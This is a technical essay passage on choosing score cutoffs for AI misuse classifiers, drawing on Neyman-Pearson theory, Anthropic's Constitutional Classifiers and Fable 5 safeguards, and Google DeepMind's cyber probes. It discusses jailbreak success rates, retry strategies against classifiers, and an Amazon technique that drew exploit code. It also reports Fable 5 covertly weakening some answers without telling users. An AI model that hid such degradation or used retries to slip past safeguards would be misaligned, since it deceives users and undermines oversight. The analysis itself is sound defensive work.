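A cutoff that keeps the false positive rate within the limit in a sample can still produce too many false positives on new cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, half of them benign, and chose the lowest cutoff that kept the false positive rate in the sample at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

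Their remedy is to aim slightly below the limit. The operator sets aside n benign requests that played no part in training, sorts their scores and considers the k-th lowest as a cutoff. The chance that the true false positive rate exceeds the limit α is at most

sum from j = k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator takes the smallest k for which this chance is acceptably low, such as 5%. The method works with any classifier and any distribution of scores, provided the requests are independent and come from the same source as future ones. Many requests from one user would break the first condition.

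With 100,000 benign scores and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the naive cutoff has 100 of those scores above it and the safer one has 83. In the running example, the safer cutoff catches about two fewer harmful requests.

A smaller sample of benign requests requires a higher cutoff, so the system catches fewer harmful requests. Even the highest benign score in the sample is a safe cutoff only if (1 − α)^n is no more than the acceptable chance of exceeding the limit, where α is the limit on the false alarm rate and n is the number of benign requests. If that chance is 5%, the sample needs 59 benign requests for a limit of 5%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 6,000 for 0.05%. An operator with a limit of 0.1% and only 3,000 benign scores would have to use the highest one as the cutoff. In the running example, it would typically be near 3.5, where the system catches 31 harmful requests instead of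 46.

The same arithmetic helps interpret test results. Anthropic reported that a classifier for detecting questions about nuclear weapons had zero false positives in a preliminary test with hundreds of synthetic cases. If 300 of those cases had been benign, the result would still be compatible with a false positive rate of almost 1%.

An operator can also limit misses instead of false alarms. Tong and colleagues did this with data on mass killings by governments, which had 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. For the best of three methods, they suggest a limit of 20% on missed killings if analysts can accept a false positive rate of up to 40%. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 5% of harmful cases, an operator needs at least 59 held-out harmful examples.

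### How Anthropic set its limits

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, applied the rule to two classifiers at once. One checked the user's input and the other checked the model's output as the model generated it, and either could block the exchange. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics related to chemical weapons.

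They then tried many pairs of cutoffs and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The pair had to meet three limits on benign prompts:

| Benign test set | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with several turns | 0.5 points above the unguarded model |
| WildChat, single questions | 5% |
| OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals | 5 points above the unguarded model |

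In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The researchers tested robustness with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training. The guarded system blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. They also invited 405 people to try to break an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of the details an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half of those details.

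These results come from different systems. The prototype that withstood the human testers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while the version with the 0.38-point increase was evaluated only with automated tests. The human results therefore provide little evidence about robustness at an acceptable false positive rate.

An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between users. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An operator who wants to protect chemists from false alarms has to set a separate limit for chemistry.

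Cunningham and colleagues had people test their successor systems at a much lower false positive rate. They set the classifiers in the first two systems below to refuse 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. They set the second stage of the third system to refuse the same share when used alone. A serious breach means that one method drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

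| System | Compute, relative to the first | Refusals on live traffic | Serious breaches found | Breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

Comparing breaches is fairer when the systems have similar refusal rates, but the counts are small. Anthropic says that the second design cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, a claim that rests on two breaches. For the last system, one breach in about 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the rates of the other three. The target questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Better evidence for the last system is that nobody,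 in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, found a method that got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The new design explains part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but not all of it. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The units may also differ, since the 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 figure counts queries, and a conversation can contain several queries.

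### Two cutoffs in sequence

The two cutoffs in a cascade can limit different kinds of error. To limit misses in their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first cutoff low enough to flag the vast majority of their collected jailbreak attempts, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The second cutoff then limited false alarms.

The final system's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%, so about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges went through. A single classifier with a cutoff as loose as the probe's would have refused all 110.

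The first cutoff also limits recall, because the second classifier only checks requests that the first one escalates. If the first stage works like the classifier in the running example, escalating 1% of benign traffic lets at most 75 of the 100 harmful requests reach the second stage. Escalating 5.5% raises that maximum to 92, and escalating 10% raises it to 96.

The table shows how many harmful requests each design catches at a false positive rate of 0.05%, assuming that the second stage is as good as the first and that the two make independent errors.

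| Design | Share of traffic the second classifier reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 0% | 39 |
| Second classifier decides the escalated cases | 5.5% | 68 |
| Sum of both scores decides the escalated cases | 5.5% | 81 |
| Sum of both scores decides every case | 100% | 83 |

The third design catches almost as many as the fourth while running the second classifier on about one request in eighteen. It resembles Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

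Real classifiers share some mistakes, so the actual gain will be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is probably why adding the probe improved robustness more than adding another separate classifier did.

### The cost ratio behind a limit

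Like any other cutoff, one set by a limit on false alarms implies a cost ratio. Neyman and Pearson's proof itself minimises the false positive rate minus a constant times recall, and then picks the constant that meets the limit. This is the cost-based rule with the ratio worked out last. Rearranging the cost-based formula for δ gives the implied ratio:

k = (1 − π) / (π × δ)

The table gives this ratio for four limits and three base rates, with the score curves of the running example.

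| Limit on false positives | Score cutoff | δ | Recall | k if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | k if 1 in 100,000 | k if 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 12 | 75% | 84 | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 118 | 46% | 8.5 | 850 | 8,500 |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 215 | 39% | 4.6 | 465 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 778 | 24% | 1.3 | 130 | 1,300 |

At the running example's base rate, an operator who sets the limit at 0.1% treats a miss as 850 times as bad as a false alarm. Tightening the limit to 0.05% lowers that ratio to 465. The 2025 prototype's 44% refusal rate would correspond to a ratio of nearly six million.

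The ratio changes with the base rate even though the cutoff does not. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, keeping the same limit makes sense only if each miss has become about ten times as serious or the old limit was too strict.

Improving the classifier changes the implied ratio much less. With a limit of 0.1%, the ratio is about 1,500 when the mean scores are two standard deviations apart, 850 at three and 1,300 at four. For F1, it falls from 168 to 4.3 over the same range. An operator who keeps the limit and improves the classifier therefore gets most of the benefit as higher recall, whereas retuning for F1 would also change the weight given to a miss.

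The implied ratio is a useful check on a limit chosen because it was a round number. If a ratio of 850 seems far too low for help with a biological weapon, the operator can accept more false alarms, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.

### How errors add up

A false positive rate of 0.05% per request sounds negligible, but people send many requests. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n requests is

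1 − (1 − f)^n

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% for a session of 100 requests and 39% for an automated task with 1,000. To keep that chance at 0.1% for a session of 100, the operator would need a rate of about 0.001% per request. In the running example, this raises the cutoff to 4.26 and cuts recall to 10%.

However, errors are rarely independent. Suppose that 1% of users work in a field where the classifier wrongly flags 5% of requests, and that it never wrongly flags anyone else. The average is still 0.05% per request, but only about 1% of sessions with 100 requests contain a false alarm. Almost all such sessions in that field contain at least one, and they average five. The operator would see the same overall rate in both cases, but in the second, a small group would find the system nearly unusable.

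False alarms also add up across classifiers. Twenty classifiers for different harms, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, could together flag 1% of benign requests. False alarms can accumulate within one answer too if a classifier scores the text as it appears, because every token, or piece of a word, could trigger one. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not stop an answer. A limit on false alarms per exchange, like their 0.1%, accounts for this buildup, unlike a limit per token.

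Misses also add up, because a user who can retry needs only one attempt to get through. With recall r, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets through is 1 − r^n. With a recall of 46%, this chance rises from 54% on the first attempt to 90% by the third. With a recall of 95%, it rises from 5% to 40% by the tenth. Resending exactly the same text to a classifier that reads only the input doesn't help, because the score stays the same. But users who learn from each refusal may get through more often than they would with independent attempts.

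However, a user with a complicated goal may need many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a user with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of success at each step. With the safeguards, they assume a 60% chance of getting an equally detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting one with half the detail, which lowers the chance of success at that step to 50%. The safeguards then reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps from about 8% to about 2 in a million. They stress that this model is simplified and that users could recover from a bad answer by asking again.

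Retries can cancel much of this protection. Suppose a user needs eight answers and the classifier has an independent 95% chance of catching each attempt. With one attempt per question, getting all eight is practically impossible. With up to 45 attempts per question, the chance is 43%. But the classifier would flag such a user well over 100 times on average, so an operator who counts flags per account could step in long before the user had all eight answers. Retries make detection easier for such an operator, since even a classifier with a recall of 46% has an 85% chance of flagging at least one of three attempts.

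### Limits set by review capacity

If people read every flagged request, the number they can read sets the cutoff. The operator ranks the requests by score and sends reviewers the highest-scoring ones until the reviewers run out of time. This is the Neyman–Pearson rule with a limit on the share flagged, which for rare harms is almost the same as a limit on the false positive rate. The table shows the results for the running example's ten million requests.

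| Requests reviewers can read | Score cutoff | Harmful requests found | Benign requests read | Extra reviews needed to find one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.29 | 10 | 90 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 23 | 977 | 127 |
| 10,000 | 3.09 | 46 | 9,954 | 850 |
| 100,000 | 2.33 | 75 | 99,925 | 8,400 |

The last column, which is the implied cost ratio plus one, helps an operator decide whether to hire more reviewers. A team that reads 1,000 requests finds one harmful request for every 43 it reads, but just below the cutoff only one in 127 is harmful.

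*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such a ranking. After each response, Claude assesses the conversation and gives it a priority score for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. In ten million benign conversations, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms, so reviewers need the priority score as well as the flag.

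With a fixed number of reviews, unlike a fixed false positive rate, recall changes with traffic. If traffic doubles and the team can still read only 1,000 requests, recall in the running example falls from 23% to 18%. A burst of obvious misuse has a larger effect, because 1,000 crude harmful requests that all score above the rest would take up every review, and the team would find none of the original 100 harmful requests. A cutoff set from benign scores would still flag the same requests as before, but the operator would need to group the crude ones or handle them automatically so that reviewers had time for the others.

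## Choosing the cutoff by weighted error rates or a safety margin

A developer can also weight each error rate and choose the cutoff with the lowest weighted total. Google DeepMind's researchers did this in January 2026 for classifiers that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. Anthropic chose its cutoff less formally when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign. Both choices imply a cost ratio between false negatives and false positives.

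### The weights in Google's paper

Kramár and colleagues measured their probes on several collections of prompts, each with its own error rate. The error is the miss rate for attacks and the false positive rate for benign prompts. They chose the cutoff τ that minimises

Σ wᵢ × (error rate on collection i) / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 5 for missed attacks, 50 for flagged ordinary traffic and 2 for flagged benign security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic but could accept occasional ones on security questions. Their other reason was that attacks are very rare. (The text has "true negatives are very rare", evidently a slip.)

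They list only two collections for choosing the cutoff, one of 8,283 ordinary short prompts and one of 483 short attacks. The weight of 2 therefore did not affect the cutoff, only the overall score they used to compare finished classifiers on test data.

### Turning the weights into a cost ratio

Suppose a slightly lower cutoff raises recall by a and the false positive rate by b. The weighted total changes by 50b − 5a, so the lower cutoff is better as long as a/b is more than 10. For a small change, a/b is the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, so the best cutoff has δ = 10. In general,

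δ = weight on the false positive rate / weight on the miss rate

Equal weights give δ = 1, the cutoff that maximises balanced accuracy.

Google's weights apply to rates and not to individual requests, so they would make a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack only if attacks were as common as benign prompts. In the running example, one percentage point of the false positive rate is 100,000 benign requests, while one point of recall is a single harmful request. With weights of 50 and 5, those 100,000 false alarms are as bad as ten misses, so the cost ratio k is about 10,000.

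| Weights (misses : ordinary false positives) | δ | Score cutoff | Recall | False positive rate | k if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | k if 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 : 50 | 10 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 : 50 | 50 | 2.80 | 58% | 0.25% | 20 | 2,000 |

On the two collections used to set the cutoff, the same weights make one missed attack count as much as only 1.7 false alarms, because those collections contain just 17 benign prompts for every attack.

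With fixed weights, as with a limit on false alarms, the cutoff stays the same when the base rate changes, and the implied cost ratio k changes instead. An operator who wants to keep k fixed has to set the ratio of the false positive weight to the miss weight to (1 − π)/(πk). The rarity of attacks is therefore a good reason to weight the false positive rate heavily, but choosing how heavily also requires a judgment about how bad a miss is.

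The weights of 2 for security questions and 50 for ordinary prompts apply to error rates, so they don't mean that wrongly flagging one security question matters only 1/25 as much as wrongly flagging one ordinary prompt. Security questions are a small part of traffic, so one percentage point of them is far fewer requests than one percentage point of ordinary prompts. If they make up 1 in 26 benign requests, the weights treat each false alarm as equally bad in both groups. If they make up 1 in 100, each wrongly flagged security question counts about four times as much as a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt.

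### What happened when one weight changed

An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues dropped that weight because it led to probes that missed far too many attacks. The next table compares the two sets of weights for the probe design they selected for further experiments.

| Test collection | Error | Weights 5 : 2 : 50 | Weights 1 : 2 : 50 |
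|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary long prompts | flagged | 1.2% | 0.37% |
| Benign security questions | flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Benign security conversations | flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks within long prompts | missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | missed | 26% | 39% |
| Known jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 7.7% |
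| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | missed | 42% | 70% |

With the higher weight on misses, the probe flags more than three times as many ordinary short prompts and misses about half as many short attacks. If these rates held for ten million requests with 100 attacks, the probe would catch eight more attacks and raise about 49,000 more false alarms, or roughly 6,000 for each extra attack caught. Using the higher weight is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm. As expected, that figure lies between the ratios of 2,000 and 10,000 implied by the two sets of weights.

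The two columns may differ in the probe as well as the cutoff. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error, so changing the weights could change which version they kept. Some of the rates also come from small samples. The percentages for benign security questions are consistent with a set of about 150 questions, in which case the drop from 6.7% to 2.0% would mean three false alarms instead of ten.

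The weights also affect which classifier looks best. The prompted language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no cutoff to set, so their error rates are the same under both sets of weights.

| Classifier | Weighted test error, 5 : 2 : 50 | Weighted test error, 1 : 2 : 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |

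The order reverses completely. Flash misses fewer attacks than Pro but flags more benign prompts, so it does better when misses count for more. Totals can't be compared across the two columns, because Flash's total falls by a third even though its decisions don't change.

Kramár and colleagues also tried scoring classifiers with hard limits on the false positive rate, but found the jumps in the score confusing. A classifier just over such a limit can score far worse than one just under it, whereas a weighted total changes gradually.

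They used another rule when searching for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score. This rule used the largest weighted error instead of the total, with a weight of 200 on ordinary false positives and 4 on misses. If those were the only two errors, the best cutoff would make the weighted errors equal, so the miss rate would be 50 times the false positive rate. In the running example, that cutoff is a score of 2.50, where δ is about 20. Adding the errors with the same 50-to-1 weights gives δ = 50 and a cutoff of 2.80, so the weights determine a cutoff only once the rule for combining the errors is specified.

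The weighted total can also set both thresholds in a cascade. Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model, then let the probe clear the lowest-scoring prompts and flag the highest-scoring ones, beginning with the decisions that add least to the weighted total. The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about 8% of prompts to the language model and had a lower test error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The cascade needs no random choice between thresholds, which an attacker could exploit by resending a request until it got through.

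These results are only as reliable as the collections they are based on. One of the other probe designs flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary long ones. Its cutoff was chosen without any long prompts, so no weighting of the error rates could have prevented this.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic describes its cutoffs for Fable 5 in words and diagrams instead of error weights. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which amounts to a low cutoff on the probability of harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

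A margin helps against jailbreaks as well as ordinary misses. Many jailbreaks only make a harmful request look somewhat more innocent, so a system with a wide margin may still block it. Suppose a jailbreak lowers every harmful score in the running example by 1. Recall falls from 46% to 14% at a cutoff of 3.09, and from 93% to 69% at a cutoff of 1.50. However, the system flags 67 times as many benign requests at the lower cutoff as at the higher one.

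Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups in a later post:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
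| Benign | debugging, secure coding, log analysis | allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Blocking a penetration tester is not an error by this standard, even if the work is legitimate. The classifier recognises types of request, because legitimate and harmful cases often differ in who is asking and with what permission. Precision measured against Anthropic's categories could therefore be high even if very few blocked users intend harm. To estimate the cost of false alarms, an operator would also need to count the legitimate users in the high-risk group.

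At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The company said it had tuned them conservatively so it could release the model quickly.

The 5% figure is hard to compare with a false positive rate per request, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were presumably correct. If each session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, blocks in 5% of sessions would mean blocks on about 0.26% of requests. With the running example's score curves and base rate, a false positive rate of 0.26% per request implies a cost ratio of about 2,000, and a rate of 5% implies about 65,000. The true ratio could lie outside this range, but even 2,000 is more than twice the ratio of 850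 implied by a 0.1% limit.

The launch tests suggest that the wide margin stopped most simple misuse. In one outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour), but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Zhang and colleagues later reported that, since June, Claude's assessments of its own conversations had revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Even with a wide margin, an operator needs other ways to find what the classifiers miss.

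### Complaints and a tighter cyber classifier

Users soon encountered the effects of the safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

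The strongest criticism Goldman describes was that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests related to building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, far less than the visible switches. But a user who doesn't know about a false alarm can't rephrase the request, try another model or complain, so each hidden false alarm can do more damage than a visible one. Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

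Another change made the cyber classifier stricter. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

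According to Anthropic, blocking this technique prevents little harm, because several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all the models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. A cost-based rule would therefore give little weight to missing it, which makes the extra false alarms hard to justify by this technique alone. They may have been worth accepting as a condition for getting the model back into use, or as protection against more serious versions of the technique.

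### What an 85% cut in fallbacks means

Anthropic's biology safeguards were even broader at launch. Its earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 was capable enough that the company no longer trusted a narrow filter and blocked almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Biologists were no worse off with the broad filter than with that delay, and everyone else got the model sooner, though biologists still lost a great deal compared with an ideal filter.

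In August 2026, Anthropic released a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) by about 85% in its tests. A developer can get such a reduction in three ways, which affect recall differently. Suppose the cutoff in the running example is 2.27, so the system flags about 117,000 benign requests and catches 77 of the 100 harmful ones. An 85% reduction would leave about 17,500 false alarms.

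| Change | How it reaches 17,500 false alarms | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cutoff | raise it from 2.27 to 2.92 | 53 |
| Improve the classifier | separate the mean scores by 3.65 instead of 3, and use a cutoff of 2.92 | 77 |
| Redefine what to block | allow the topics that caused 85% of the false alarms | 77, if none of the harmful requests are in those topics |

Anthropic's update combined at least the last two. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules that separates permitted from blocked content, and described benign uses in much more detail. It then produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. Users should now see far fewer switches when they ask about lab results, symptoms or school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for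 professional biology research.

Raising the cutoff would probably have been a poor way to fix the launch version. A classifier trained to recognise almost any biology will give "What is protein?" a high score, because the question is about biology. A higher cutoff would therefore let through obscure or disguised requests before the most ordinary ones. Changing the definition deals with the ordinary questions directly.

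Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no recall figure. The 85% also counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it is not a reduction in the false positive rate. Readers can conclude that users got many more answers from Fable 5, but not how much recall Anthropic gave up, if any. Anthropic could show the tradeoff by reporting both the old and new classifiers' recall on the same harmful requests and their false positive rates on the same benign traffic.

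### Why a weaker model makes false alarms cheaper

Anthropic could accept so many false alarms partly because a flagged user usually still gets an answer. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the company called this far better for the user than a refusal. Since August, flagged biology requests have gone to the newer Opus 5.

A benchmark for AI agents called Agents' Last Exam gives a rough idea of the difference. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports the share of tasks completed:

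| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | 22.8% |
| Safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| All Fable 5 tasks together | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 used for everything | 15.8% |

The first three rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 had refused those tasks instead, its overall pass rate would have been about 19%. If it would have passed 22.8% of them itself, switching to Opus lowered the overall pass rate by about a quarter as much as refusing would have. This estimate is rough because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also reports that Fable 5's accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures.

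Suppose that one missed harmful request is as bad as 10,000 wrong refusals, and that a wrong switch to a weaker model is a quarter as bad as a wrong refusal. If the weaker model gives no harmful help, a miss is as bad as 40,000 wrong switches, so the likelihood-ratio cutoff in the running example falls from 10 to 2.5.

| Action | Score cutoff | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Total cost |
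|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2.27 | 77 | 117,000 | 349,000 |
| Switch models, same cutoff | 2.27 | 77 | 117,000 | 261,000 |
| Switch models, new cutoff | 1.81 | 88 | 355,000 | 205,000 |

Switching models reduces the cost even at the same cutoff, and lowering the cutoff reduces it further. False alarms triple, but the system catches 11 more harmful requests. An operator who judged the system only by its false positive rate would think it had become worse.

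The benefit depends on the weaker model being less helpful to people with harmful aims. If c is the cost of a wrong switch as a share of the cost of a wrong refusal, and g is the share of the harm that the switch prevents, the best rule is to switch when

odds of harm ≥ c / (g × k)

where k is the cost ratio for refusals. With c at one quarter, a weaker model that prevented only a quarter of the harm would cancel the advantage, and the cutoff would return to 2.27. In the Amazon case, g may have been close to zero, since Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus has safety checks of its own, which would raise g if they blocked the request again.

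The cost c also varies between users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request can trigger another switch because it is still in the conversation. One false alarm early in a long conversation can therefore affect many answers. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

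Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops, so c is close to 1. The same cutoff can therefore be reasonable for someone using the Claude app and too low for an automated service. A developer who expects many false alarms would gain more from setting up the switch than from a small change in the cutoff.

Billing affects c too. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model produces any output. It does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says false positive rates are lowest in these categories. In other categories, requests blocked this early are free. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but honest users also pay when these classifiers block their requests by mistake.

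### Separate access for verified users

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model, through two recently expanded verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

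Verification can reduce false alarms without a better classifier because it separates groups with different base rates. Suppose the cost ratio is 10,000 and harmful requests are ten times rarer among verified users than in the running example. As in the earlier table for that cost ratio, the score cutoff for verified users rises from 2.27 to 3.04, which cuts their false positive rate tenfold. Recall for this group also falls from 77% to 49%, which is acceptable only if verification keeps out most people who would misuse the model. An attacker who stole a verified account would also get the more lenient cutoff.

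## Moving a cutoff to live traffic and checking it

Developers usually test misuse classifiers on data that are a third or a half harmful, because a test set with realistic proportions would contain almost no harmful examples. A cutoff that works well on this harm-heavy data can work very badly on live traffic, and a small test set may not reveal the problem.

### Tuning F1 on a balanced test set

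Suppose a developer tests the classifier from the running example on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests and keeps the cutoff with the highest F1. That cutoff is a score of 1.46, and its F1 on the test set is 0.93. On the ten million live requests, the classifier catches 94 of the 100 harmful ones at this cutoff but also flags about 730,000 benign ones. Only about one flag in 7,700 is correct, and F1 falls to 0.0003.

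The likelihood ratio at this cutoff is about 0.88. Since that is below 1, the system flags some requests whose scores are slightly more typical of benign use than of harmful use.

If the developer tunes F1 at the live base rate instead, the system catches 9 harmful requests and flags 66 benign ones. Tuning F1 can therefore give a cutoff that raises very many false alarms or one that misses most of the harm, depending on the base rate in the tuning data. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio that each cutoff implies on live traffic.

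| Harmful share of the tuning data | Score cutoff | F1 on the tuning data | Harmful requests flagged live | Benign requests flagged live | Implied cost ratio k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 94 | 730,000 | 114,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.12 | 0.83 | 81 | 170,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.77 | 0.63 | 59 | 28,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.36 | 0.10 | 9 | 66 | 19 |

With F1, the mix of harmful and harmless requests in a test set changes the weight of a missed harmful request by a factor of 6,000, even if the developer chose that mix for convenience.

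F1 on the balanced test set doesn't show which cutoff is best for live traffic. The cutoff of 4.36 has the highest F1 on live traffic but an F1 of only 0.16 on the balanced set, so anyone who saw only the balanced results would reject it.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

An operator who sets a cutoff from costs needs probabilities that are right for live traffic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a correction that doesn't require retraining the classifier. For two classes, it is easiest to write in odds:

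live odds = test-set odds × (live base-rate odds / test-set base-rate odds)

This follows from Bayes' rule, because only the base-rate odds change if a score's likelihood ratio is the same in both places.

A request that scores 0.9 with a classifier calibrated on a balanced test set has test-set odds of 9 to 1 of being harmful. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in the test set and 1 to 99,999 in the running example's live traffic, so the request's live odds are 9/99,999, or about 0.00009. Odds this small are almost equal to the probability, so the request has roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful.

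The operator can also leave the scores alone and convert the cutoff. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the live odds cutoff is 1 to 10,000, which corresponds to a score of 0.91 on the balanced scale. The cutoff that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests is 0.992, and the live F1 cutoff is 0.9998. These three cutoffs catch 77, 46 and 9 harmful requests, so rounding scores to two decimals would lose much of the information needed to apply them.

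Small calibration errors on the test set can also become large relative errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that an error in the log-odds keeps its size after the correction.

Suppose a request scores 0.99 when its correct test-set score is 0.9. Its odds are then 11 times too high, and its estimated probability on live traffic is 0.1% instead of 0.009%. For a cost-based cutoff, this error has the same effect as getting the cost ratio wrong by a factor of 11.

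The correction never changes the ranking of the requests, so an operator who sets the cutoff by a limit on false alarms doesn't need it.

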